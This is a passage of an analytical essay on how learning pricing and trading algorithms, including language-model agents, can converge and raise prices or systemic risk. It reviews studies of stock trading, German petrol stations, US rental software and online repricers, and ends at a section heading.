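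In some runs the early consensus lasted, and the three leading companies still had more than 60 per cent of first choices at the end. Most of the variation between runs came from which companies were in the market. Showing agents the companies' true reliability instead of customer ratings had no detectable effect on how concentrated the choices were. However, reliability in this simulation affected only reviews, never whether a load arrived.

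Showing each company's remaining capacity worked much better. The top three's final share was 29 per cent, compared with 46 per cent without the display, and the shippers' surplus roughly doubled. Mixing models from the three developers gave 41 per cent, which was too close to 46 to show a clear effect in five runs. The capacity figures changed after every load, so agents choosing at different times of day saw different numbers and had a reason to choose differently, even if they would have judged the same list the same way.

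## Trading agents that learn from the same prices

Traders in a large share market have more data in common than the shipping agents did. A shop's program learns from its own sales, which rivals can't see, but every trader sees the same return on a given share. Two programs that apply the same method to the same price history will make the same forecasts, even if neither has ever traded.

Once the programs trade, they change the prices they will learn from next. Suppose a share used to rise by 3 per cent in the month after a certain kind of news. Several programs learn this, buy as soon as the news appears, and together push the price up at once by half the rise they predict. When they forecast 3 per cent, the price jumps by 1.5 and only 1.5 is left for the rest of the month. If they retrain on that month alone, they forecast 1.5, buy less, and leave a rise of 2.25. Further retraining gives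 forecasts of 2.25, 1.875 and 2.06, approaching 2. That forecast is performatively stable, because trading on it leaves a rise of 2. Every program ends up with the same forecast, whatever it predicted at the start.

The records never show how the share's price would have moved without these programs. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) point out in *(Deep) Learning to Trade* that this affects even a program trained only on old data, because earlier programs helped set the old prices.

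### Learning while others explore

Gufler and his co-authors tested what happens when several traders learn at once. They simulated the market for each of ten US stocks, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and estimated other investors' demand from data for 1982 to 2021. One, two or five programs divided their money between the stock and a safe asset. Each used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from the results of the program's own trades. The programs saw company characteristics and a price that did not yet include their own orders, but nothing that depended on anyone's past trades. They therefore could not punish one another, which rules out collusion.

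The researchers compared the programs with ideal traders who know exactly how prices form. A single program with wealth equal to 1 per cent of the stock's market value earned about 3.7 per cent a period, while an ideal trader earned 4.6 per cent. Five programs with combined wealth equal to 10 per cent of that value lost about 1.8 per cent a period on average, while five ideal traders would have gained 1.2 per cent.

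Exploration causes part of the trouble. During training, every program chose at random how much stock to hold, and these random orders moved the price and added noise to the returns the others were learning from. Training also differed from the market the programs would later face, because exploring programs buy at random times, whereas trained programs tend to buy when the same public signals look good, which raises the price for all of them. The five ideal traders allowed for this and put 29 percentage points less of their wealth into the stock than a single small trader would, while the five programs cut their share by only 7 points.

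To isolate the effect of training conditions, Gufler and colleagues trained one program alongside ideal traders and another alongside exploring programs, then tested both against the same trained rivals. The program trained with ideal traders earned up to 2.8 per cent more. But in the market with five large traders, where a program earned 3.9 percentage points less than the best possible reply to its rivals would have, turning off the rivals' exploration during training recovered only 1.0 point. The other 2.9 points came from the difficulty of learning a good policy even when the rivals' policies stayed fixed.

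In the pricing models, by contrast, independent experiments helped sellers learn the right demand. Those sellers made small changes around the prices they were charging. The traders explored across the whole range of possible holdings and then stopped, so what they had learned no longer matched the market.

The study shows that the traders reacted to irrelevant details. The average share of wealth in the stock varied even when the useful part of the information stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these errors cancel out if different programs react to different details, but they add up if the programs react to the same ones. The study does not show whether the traders became alike, because it averages their policies.

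### Two routes to cautious trading

Traders who know more than the market can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two traders know a share is worth 12 more than its current price, each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. Neither can earn more by changing only the amount it buys. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But a trader who buys 4.5 while the other buys 3 earns 20.25. Each trader is therefore tempted to break from the more profitable joint strategy, as in the two-firm market, except that the traders profit together by keeping the price too close to its old level instead of too high.

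Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders of this kind with Q-learning programs. The programs remembered only the previous period's price and asset value. They learned to hold back their orders in many different markets, and did so in one of two ways.

One mechanism was a price trigger. The programs could not see each other's orders, so they treated a larger price move than expected as a sign that someone had bought too much. They then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit. This is collusion in the sense used for pricing programs. It works only if the price reveals informed orders clearly enough for the traders to detect cheating, but those orders don't move the price so much that they eliminate the profit. Dou and colleagues prove that these conditions cannot both hold if prices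 are already efficient or if there is a lot of noise trading, meaning orders unrelated to the share's value.

In those other markets the programs held back because of a learning error. Suppose one of our two traders tries buying 4 units while the other buys 3. The first trader loses 4 if noise traders happen to push the price up by 6, and earns 44 if they push it down by 6. The average of 20 is better than the 18 from buying 3. But a program that starts with the loss will seldom try 4 again, like the shops that gave up on a good price after a few bad weeks. A program that starts with the gain will keep buying 4 until ordinary results bring its estimate down to about 20. Bad luck therefore affects the programs' choices for longer than good luck does, which makes them too cautious.

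Dou and colleagues call this collusion too, although no threat sustains it. The programs become alike because they share a flaw in how they learn. A program using this method would be cautious even if its rivals used a different one. But the shared profit depends on the rivals having the same flaw, because a trader that learned the true averages would buy more.

### When both sides gain from a high price

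In *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025), two trading agents reach high prices without punishment or a mistake in learning. A market maker decides how far a purchase will raise the price and a sale will lower it, and a market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Each agent adjusts its settings by gradient steps, small changes in the direction that increases its expected wealth. Wealth is cash plus shares valued at the current market price.

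Suppose the maker has 60 shares, the taker has 40, and the price is 10. The taker buys one share and the price rises to 10.1. The taker's wealth increases by 4 and the maker's by 6, because every share they already owned is now worth 0.1 more. The trade itself only moves cash and shares between them, so the whole gain comes from the higher price. If purchases move the price more than sales do, repeated buying and selling will push the price up further.

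Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of gradient methods reaches overpricing in finite time and stays there. The result holds whether the agents optimize for the next period or the distant future. It does not hold if the agents' combined shareholding is zero, because one agent's gain is then the other's loss.

The programs by Dou and colleagues made prices reflect good and bad news too slowly, whereas these agents push prices above the share's underlying value. These agents share an interest in the price, but they do not have to become alike, and could hardly do so with such different jobs. The model has no third trader who could profit by selling the overpriced shares, and the wealth exists only at the quoted price, so I do not expect the result to carry over directly to a market with many sellers.

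### A multiplier for shared errors

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, ask how much worse a price error becomes when many traders share it. They combine four quantities:

coupling = adoption × signal correlation × feedback / price impact

multiplier = 1 / (1 − coupling)

Adoption is the share of institutions that use AI to trade. Signal correlation measures how similar their programs' errors are. Feedback is the fraction of a price error that passes into the asset's underlying value, for example when a lower share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Price impact is how far an order moves the price.

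The multiplier adds up the losses from repeated rounds of damage. Suppose a shared error causes a loss of 10 and the coupling is 0.25. The lower price damages the underlying value, programs that retrain on the new data make more pessimistic estimates, and the next round adds 2.5. Later rounds add 0.625, 0.156 and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.25), or about 13.3. Without feedback the coupling is zero, so correlated errors make prices more volatile but do not cause further rounds of loss.

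Meng and Chen put adoption at 0.70, signal correlation at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and give a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for the coupling. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18 to 54 per cent larger than without AI. Feedback is the least certain of these numbers. They estimate it from how slowly the gap closes between a share's price and its value based on analysts' forecasts, and they acknowledge that slow learning by investors or common shocks could also make the gap close slowly.

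The model's treatment of price impact is also open to doubt. In the model, a market maker can partly predict the orders of similar programs, so price impact falls as adoption rises. Because price impact is in the coupling's denominator, the coupling then grows faster than adoption. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, Meng and Chen (2026) describe the fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, although a market is normally considered deeper when orders move the price less. They also acknowledge that more informed traders could instead lead the market maker to protect itself, which would raise price impact. The coupling might then grow more slowly than adoption. I would use the multiplier to see which quantities matter, but would not rely on its size.

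### What fund holdings can show

The 70 per cent adoption figure comes from trends in the similarity of institutions' portfolios. Meng and Chen use Form 13F filings, in which large US investment managers list their shareholdings every quarter. The study compares managers with at least $500 million and scores each pair from 0 for no shared holdings to 1 for identical proportions. The average score rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7 to 51.9 per cent.

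This is a real increase in similarity, but AI is only one possible cause. Suppose that two managers each own $20 million of the same large company and $80 million of another company that the other manager does not own. Their similarity is about 0.06. If the large company's share price doubles and nothing else changes, their similarity rises to 0.20, although neither manager has traded. A long boom in a few very large companies could therefore make portfolios more alike even if software played no part.

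Meng and Chen try to separate AI from such causes with an instrumental variable, a quantity that should affect similarity only through AI adoption. They score each manager's "technology receptivity" and multiply it by the average similarity of the other managers. But the score is the fraction of the manager's 2013–2015 portfolio in the 50 most widely held securities. A manager who owns popular shares will tend to look more like other managers when those shares do well, with or without AI.

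The analysis controls for index tracking and for exposure to very large companies, and the relationship persists among managers with no passive investments. Substituting trends in mentions of blockchain, cloud computing or sustainable investing gives much weaker results. The number of US company filings mentioning "artificial intelligence" also rose along with portfolio similarity, from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021 onward. However, the correlation of 0.55 is based on at most twelve annual figures, and two unrelated upward trends could easily produce it.

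Another reason for caution is that average similarity jumped to 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic. AI adoption cannot have risen and fallen that sharply within half a year, so share prices or a common reaction to the crisis must explain most of the spike, and either could have contributed to the longer trend. Meng and Chen call their results suggestive causal evidence. I think they are weaker than that, because the main comparison has no data on which managers used AI or when they started. It is circular to estimate adoption from the convergence that adoption is meant to explain.

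### Signals that lose their value

A pattern in prices becomes less profitable as more traders exploit it, which should give some of them a reason to leave. Meng and Chen express this as a half-life, the time a trading signal takes to lose half of its initial excess return:

half-life = ln 2 / (natural decay rate + extra decay from AI trading)

Their natural rate of 0.012 a month gives a half-life of about 58 months. At their estimates of current adoption and correlation, the half-life is 18 months, which requires a total rate of 0.0385 a month. AI trading would therefore have to add more than twice the natural rate.

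In the model, trading reduces the signal's effect on returns to a fraction of its original size, equal to the natural rate divided by the total rate. Here that fraction is 0.012 / 0.0385, or 31 per cent. A program retrained on the new data would therefore estimate that the signal is less than a third as strong as before. This estimate is correct for a trader who has to compete with the others, but the drop could easily be mistaken for the result of a change in the economy.

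The 18-month figure comes from the formula and assumed values; Meng and Chen did not measure how long real signals lasted. Their simulation also produces a 42 per cent rise in portfolio similarity, compared with 12 per cent in the actual filings.

Even if the speed is right, decay does not necessarily make traders different. In the model, traders who abandon a worn-out signal move their money to the remaining ones, which then wear out faster. The most crowded signals wear out first, unless new mispricings keep renewing them. If ten programs drop the same signal in the same month and choose the same replacement, they remain alike. They would diverge only if the market offered many signals of similar value and the programs searched for them in different ways.

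### August 2007

Traders in a crowded position also risk others getting out first. Meng and Chen cite Khandani and Lo's 2011 study of August 2007, when quantitative funds sold positions together to reduce their borrowing and suffered extreme losses.

Suppose funds A and B each own $100 million of the same shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money, and neither may hold shares worth more than five times its capital. A sells some shares for reasons of its own, and the price falls by 4 per cent. B now has $96 million of shares, the same debt and only $16 million of capital. It has to sell $16 million of shares to get back within its limit, which lowers the price again and may force A to sell more.

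The two funds need only similar holdings and borrowed money for this to happen, whatever B forecasts. They may have come to hold the same shares by studying the same price history or by reading the same research, and we can't determine which from the losses alone. The episode happened about nine years before Meng and Chen's start date for the AI period, so this kind of crash doesn't require modern AI.

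Meng and Chen propose a way to tell forced selling from shared forecasting errors. If funds have to sell at different speeds, their returns should spread out in a crisis, whereas the returns of funds that share errors should stay about as close together as before. Among institutions that disclosed using AI, the spread was 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, a change that is not statistically significant. Among the others, it was 1.41 times as large. The direction of the difference fits their theory, but they concede that quarterly data with few crises make this a weak test. Their evidence on events within a trading day is weaker still, because their model generated those figures.

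### Shared blind spots

Traders can also have the same weakness without making the same forecasts. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* divides each forecast into two stages: a representation turns raw market data into features, and a readout assigns a weight to each feature. Suppose two programs both track recent price trends and volatility but ignore how much other traders have borrowed. If one gives more weight to trends, their forecasts will differ on most days, but both will miss the warning that heavy borrowing gives of a wave of forced selling.

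The paper proves a limit on the gap between two programs' forecasts. The limit depends on how different their readouts and representations are, and it shrinks as the representations become more alike. The programs retrain their readouts on realised returns after every period, but the paper assumes that their representations drift towards a common one, as if firms were adopting the same base model. It therefore explains what shared representations might do, but does not show that learning from the market produces them. The effect of shared representations on crashes is also a hypothesis.

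In the studies by Gufler, Dou, Foscari and their co-authors, the traders all learned from the results of their own trades. But most experiments with language models compare models after their training has ended, so any similarity comes from that training or from what the models read during the test. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value, and found that the rest was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

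Averaging over many traders does not remove a correlated error. For N traders,

variance of the average = (1 − correlation) × variance / N + correlation × variance

In this experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and the last term was 0.010. The average of ten models would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, and the average of a thousand would still have a variance of 0.010. If the ten models were independent, their average would have a variance of only 0.002.

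Not all of this agreement is clearly excess. The scenarios also varied price trends, volatility and analysts' views, and Ross and colleagues did not subtract the agreement that came from sensible responses to these. Two good models might react the same way to an analyst's report because it contains useful information. The link with capability also comes from 21 pairs of just seven models, which provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would.

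In one set of market simulations, agreement among agents made prices more accurate when their information was good and less accurate when it was bad. Each market mixed agents using one model with traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Prices followed these changes more closely as agents replaced more of the random traders. Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With these comments, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large when all traders used the model as when all traded at random. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures obedience to bad advice.

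Even when trading agents run on several models, one model may place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, filled simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only the wording of company news. Agents running on Mistral placed 17.5 per cent of the orders when the news was a factual report of layoffs, and 57.4 per cent when the report added explanations. In six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21 per cent of trading decisions from one family to another. The models were small, and the experiment did not measure whether prices became less accurate.

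### Less herding, but the same adviser

Language models seem less likely than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino in which 32 finance professionals traded in turn. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and saw the earlier trades. Depending on the version, four language models followed their private clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models set the clue aside because of earlier trades at most 9 per cent of the time, while the professionals did so about 20 per cent of the time.

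Agents that ignore the crowd can miss useful information in earlier trades, and they can still all make the same mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. They had learned what these colours usually mean, so they shared the same habit even though their clues were independent. In a real market, the clues may not be independent either. If thousands of investors ask one model about the same share, each can follow its answer without knowing what anyone else has done.

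*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests for this effect in US markets. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Trading volume among individual investors fell by 5.6 per cent during outages, so some of them were evidently using ChatGPT. Volatility also fell, by 27.5 per cent for the part common to the whole market and by 12.1 per cent for the part specific to single companies. The strongest common pattern in share prices explained 11.4 per cent of their movement during outages and 17.0 per cent at other times.

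These results are consistent with investors acting together because they consult the same source. The paper also finds that retail selling at ordinary times predicted further price falls over the next few minutes, then a recovery over several days, which suggests overreaction more than good information. This pattern weakened or reversed during outages, but the paper found no equally clear pattern for buying.

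The link to what people asked ChatGPT is indirect, because the study had no records of conversations or individual accounts and inferred disagreement from unusual trading volume. The size of the imbalance between retail buying and selling did not change significantly during ChatGPT outages, although it became more variable. Some investors may have switched to another AI tool during outages, which would make the measured effect too small. Comparing hours with and without a shared adviser also cannot show whether investors or models grow more alike as they learn from the market's results.

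## Evidence from fuel, rental and online retail prices

Researchers who study shop and rental prices face the same limits as those who study investors. They can see what a petrol station or a landlord charges, but the software that chose the price is usually a trade secret. Suppose that A and B both charge 4, both buy pricing software, and a year later both charge 5. Several explanations would fit:

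- Learned collusion: each program has learned to answer price cuts with price cuts.
- Shared error: each program has misjudged its customers because the two prices moved together.
- A common vendor: one company's software sets both prices and takes both firms' profits into account.
- Better demand prediction: demand has grown, and the software noticed sooner than a manager would have.
- Unequal speed: one program reacts faster than the other, and the slower firm sets its price with that in mind.

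The two firms' policies don't have to become more alike in any of these cases, so a rise in prices alone is not evidence of convergence.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the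 co-authors, describe the method in a summary with the same title.

A station might buy software because of something else that affects its profits, such as hiring a better manager. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology, but it is unlikely to base a national decision on one station's circumstances.

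Adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by about 15 per cent on average, but not for stations with no rival in their postcode. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none adopted, while MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a webinar by Ershov, gives 30 per cent.

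These comparisons count against better demand prediction as the explanation, since it should also have helped stations without rivals. They also make it less likely that some brands told their stations to charge more, since that would have raised margins even where only one station adopted. But the comparison with stations that have no rivals is imprecise. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated a rise of 0.9 cents per litre for stations with rivals and 0.3 cents for those without. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so the true effects could be equal.

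The draft also reports how margins changed over time in two-station postcodes where both stations adopted. The ranges below are calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| Time since both stations adopted | Rise in margin, cents per litre | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Over a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs slowly learned to collude. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether margins jumped after a year or rose steadily from the start. They come from only about 100 postcodes, few of which had more than a year of data after both stations adopted the programs. Clark and Ershov's later summary does not mention the delay.

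The delay also doesn't match the simulated Q-learners well. Those programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, whereas a station that began changing its price more often changed it about nine times a day, or 3,300 times a year. Vendors say their software first trains on past data, which could shorten the process.

Assad and colleagues argue that programs which had simply failed to learn to compete would have charged high prices from the beginning. But in Baek and colleagues' model, the firms' shared error about demand builds up gradually, and more slowly when they have longer records from before they adopted the software. A delay before prices rise could therefore come from either learned collusion or misjudged demand.

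The stations' reactions to each other are more informative. When both stations had adopted, the probability that one would follow the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar rise for price increases. Programs that ignore rivals' prices, like those of Baek and colleagues, would not react this way. Some of the extra speed comes from the method, which used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption, but that does not explain the difference between cuts and increases. Part of the effect appeared in the first six months, when it could have come from a rule the vendor had written in advance.

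The average gap between the two stations' prices did not change significantly after both adopted, so both prices must have risen by similar amounts. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive was the cheaper one on about 10 per cent of days. This almost never happened once both stations had adopted.

It is also unclear whose software the stations used. A trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i Systems had been selling in Germany since the summer of 2017, and Harrington (2024) describes its software as widely adopted there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that coordination may require similar programs, which would explain why prices rose only when every station adopted software. That is possible, but two stations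 that both use software may use very different products.

### Rental software in the United States

For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) identified which pricing software each landlord used by searching archived industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media profiles. They then matched the results to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software. Until 2017, the two main products were RealPage's YieldStar and its rival, LRO.

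Calder-Wang and Kim first used the 2008–2010 recession to distinguish better responses to demand from coordination. Software that tracks demand should cut rents quickly in a slump and fill more apartments, whereas software that coordinates landlords should keep rents higher and leave more apartments empty. During the recession, users charged lower rents and had higher occupancy than landlords of similar buildings who did not use the software, so the software did respond better to demand. In the recovery, users charged more and had lower occupancy. This fits both explanations, so the software may also have coordinated rents.

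They then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The share of buildings using the other product made no significant difference. Better responses to demand would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction, although a rise in costs for all users of one product could also explain the pattern.

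Finally, they tested whether landlords seemed to maximise their own profits or the joint profits of everyone using the same software. This kind of test calculates costs from prices under each assumption. Suppose that both firms in our market charge 6.5. The unit cost must be 3.75 if each firm is maximising its own profit, and 1 if they are maximising joint profit. The researcher then looks for something that affects competition but not costs, such as a new building nearby. The cost calculated under the correct assumption should not change when the building opens.

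In ten cities before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, a model in which users of the same product maximized their joint profit fitted the data better than one in which each maximized its own. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of LRO and users of RealPage's own product. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each of about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. They stress that they observed neither the algorithms nor any act of coordination.

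Sellers who misjudge demand can also price as if each counted part of its rival's profit as its own, so a test of this kind might wrongly indicate partial coordination. The error could even be limited to users of one product if the vendor updated all their prices on the same schedule. But the error is less likely if the software takes competitors' rents into account.

The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts the cost higher, at $70 a month per apartment, according to a housing group's summary, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that it used demand estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. In those estimates, a single building that raises its rent by 1 per cent loses 4.79 per cent of its demand,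 but if all buildings do so, they lose only 1.93 per cent. The Council placed each area between these two figures according to how many apartments used the software. Both the $25 and the $70 are differences between calculated rents with and without coordination, not observed rent increases.

Even $25 may seem small for landlords who coordinate fully. A 2026 PYMNTS article, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, suggests that the figure is small because apartments are usually almost full. When one landlord raises the rent, its neighbours have little room for the tenants who leave, so landlords already compete only weakly and gain less from coordinating.

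Sharing information could also change rents without any coordination, because each landlord would choose a different rent if it knew more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effects of information sharing and coordination separately for RealPage in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

### What a common vendor changes

A vendor that serves both A and B has more data than either firm's own program would have, and it may have a different goal. If it learns the true demand from both firms' records, both charge 4 when it maximises each client's profit separately and 6 when it maximises their joint profit. Pooled data can therefore accompany either low or high prices, depending on what the software maximises. Jo and colleagues treat a common vendor as the extreme case of correlated predictions, since its clients' predictions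 match from the day they install the software.

A vendor can also hurt customers without raising the average price. In Harrington's theory of third-party pricing, the vendor designs the software to earn as much as possible from selling it to firms. Prices then respond more strongly to demand, which raises the industry's profit and makes customers worse off, even though competition does not weaken.

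To see why, suppose the constant in our market's demand formula is 14 in busy weeks and 10 in quiet ones, and the two are equally common. The average is still 12.

| How both firms set prices | Busy weeks | Quiet weeks | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Each firm responds to demand separately | 4.67 | 3.33 | 32.9 |
| Both use the vendor's software | 5 | 3 | 33 |

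The vendor makes prices vary more because it accounts for how each client's price affects the other client. A firm that kept a fixed price while its rival used the software could earn no more than 32, so the software is worth up to 1 a week to that firm. If the vendor raised the prices to 6 and 4, its clients would earn 36 each. But either client could then earn 36.1 by dropping the software and charging a fixed 4.25, so neither would pay for it.

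Harrington's model complicates the evidence on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim describe quick responses to demand as a benefit of the software, and tenants do benefit when rents fall in a recession. But in the model, a vendor has a reason to make prices respond to demand more strongly than competing firms would choose. The comparison between own-profit and joint-profit maximisation doesn't test for this, because Harrington's vendor maximises neither.

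A laboratory experiment can change the vendor's goal while keeping the market the same. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people play producers in groups of three for 25 periods. Some received no advice, and others received suggested quantities based on best replies. When the researchers shifted private advice towards the monopoly quantity, people produced less than the competitive amount and earned more. With unbiased advice, people moved towards the recommended quantity faster when each got a separate recommendation than when all three got the same one. So advice can raise prices even if clients don't all see the same recommendation. The experiment did not test biased advice shared by the whole group, which would most closely match a vendor coordinating its clients.

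### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

Online shops can charge high prices even when their pricing policies are clearly different. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) gives the example of a shopper who finds the same pack of allergy tablets for $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. Even the $13 offer may be above the competitive price, although it looks like the result of competition.

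Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers can change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that retailers with faster technology respond quickly to price changes by slower retailers, and that differences in technology are related to differences in price.

Suppose that A sets its price once a week and B's program immediately responds with the price that is most profitable for B. A knows that if it raises its price by 1, B will raise its own by 0.25, so A will lose fewer customers than it would if B's price stayed the same. A's most profitable price is 4.29, and B responds with 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive price of 4, and both firms earn more than the 32 they would each earn at that price. If B's program simply matched A's price, A would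 do best to charge 6. The firms do not learn from sales, punish each other or use the same policy in either case.

This explanation does not fit the German petrol stations. In our example, both firms gain when one becomes faster, but Assad and colleagues found no significant change in a station's margin when only its rival adopted software.

Many online sellers use repricers, programs that follow a fixed rule for responding to a rival's price and usually don't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim cite work by Musolff, as well as by Brown and MacKay, showing that repricers can lead to higher prices. The nightly resets that Musolff observed on Amazon could be one cause. Suppose seller A's program resets its price to 6 every night, and during the day A's program and a rival's undercut each other by 0.5 until they reach 4. Every price change during the day is a cut, but the average price is still above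 4. The two prices also rise and fall together, which a researcher could mistake for convergence.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The table compares the explanations across the three markets. It omits language models that set prices because, as Keppo and colleagues point out, businesses began using them too recently for large field studies.

| Explanation | German fuel | US rents | Online retail |
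|---|---|---|---|
| Policies became more alike through learning | Not observed; price gap did not shrink | Not tested | Not needed |
| Learned collusion | Fits; stations follow price cuts | Possible; no test for punishment | Possible, but fixed rules are enough |
| Shared error about demand | Fits the delay, but not the response to cuts | Possible | Possible |
| Common vendor | Possible; vendors unknown | Fits well; effect limited to users of the same product | Not tested |
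| Better demand prediction | Unlikely to be the main cause | Explains part of the pattern | Not tested |
| Unequal speed | Does not fit | Not tested | Fits well |

For rents, the most useful evidence would come from a change of vendor. If a landlord switched to another product while its neighbours kept the old one, any coordination through the old vendor should end for that building. RealPage's purchase of LRO came close to testing the opposite case, in which two vendors become one. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant link between the expected increase in concentration and rents or occupancy. But RealPage says that the two products kept separate databases. If so, the purchase tested common ownership without shared data. Comparing rents before and after two products began sharing data or a model would be more useful than studying the purchase.

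For the petrol stations, the dates of retraining would help separate the effects of retraining from those of changes in demand. Suppose a vendor retrained a randomly chosen half of its clients' programs in March and the rest in June. If retraining changes the programs' policies, each group's prices should change after its own date, while a change in demand would affect both groups at once. Researchers could also test directly for convergence by giving two programs the same list of market conditions before and after retraining, then checking whether their answers had become more similar.

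Researchers could use training logs to find out why a program charges a high price. If it has misjudged demand, its estimate of the demand slope might be −1.5 when a randomised price test gives −2. If it has learned to collude, it may predict this week's sales correctly but estimate that a price cut would reduce later profits. Researchers could also check a vendor's code to see whether the software maximises each client's own profit or the clients' combined profit.

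An investigator without access to the logs could still test the software. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that technical or economic tests can reveal an algorithm's strategy because the algorithm follows predictable rules. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run pricing software in simulated markets to see whether it punishes price cuts. However, the Q-learners lost most of their extra profit when they faced an unfamiliar partner, so the investigator would need to test the programs against the same rivals they face in the real market.

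## Splitting data and separating training pipelines

If shared data or a shared vendor can push sellers' prices up together, an obvious remedy is to keep their software apart. Data partitioning gives different agents separate parts of the available data. Independent training pipelines go further and share no data, base model, code or vendor, although real pipelines are independent only in part. The case for separation has three premises:

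- Agents that learn from separate data make different errors.
- Those differences survive when the agents retrain.
- Having different errors is worth more than the data each agent gives up.

### Rarer shared errors, more individual ones

Suppose a pricing company sets prices for four shops in similar towns and has 400 weeks of comparable sales records. It could train one program on all the records or four programs on 100 weeks each. If weekly sales vary randomly by 1 and prices by 0.5, the typical error in the estimated slope of demand is 0.1 for the single program and 0.2 for each of the four. Suppose also that a shop overcharges noticeably if its program's estimate of the slope is too flat by more than 0.2.

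| Chance that | One program | Four programs |
|---|---|---|
| a particular shop overcharges | 2.3% | 16% |
| at least one shop overcharges | 2.3% | 50% |
| all four shops overcharge | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Splitting the data makes mistakes more common, but it is very unlikely that every shop makes the same one. This works because the errors come from random variation in each sample. But if the records also have a flaw, such as a rival's missing price, that makes every estimate 0.5 too flat on average, there is a 76 per cent chance that all four shops overcharge.

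Agents give up less by separating when they can use different information of the same quality. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms each hire a quarter of all applicants. Each firm's AI screens either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both firms use the same source, 69 per cent of the people they hire are highly productive. If one uses CVs and the other uses letters, the figure rises to 73 per cent without either firm giving anything up.

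The ten shops that had each charged a single price are at the other extreme. Splitting their data would lose everything they could learn from it, because only their pooled records showed how customers respond to prices.

### One, two, four or sixteen language models

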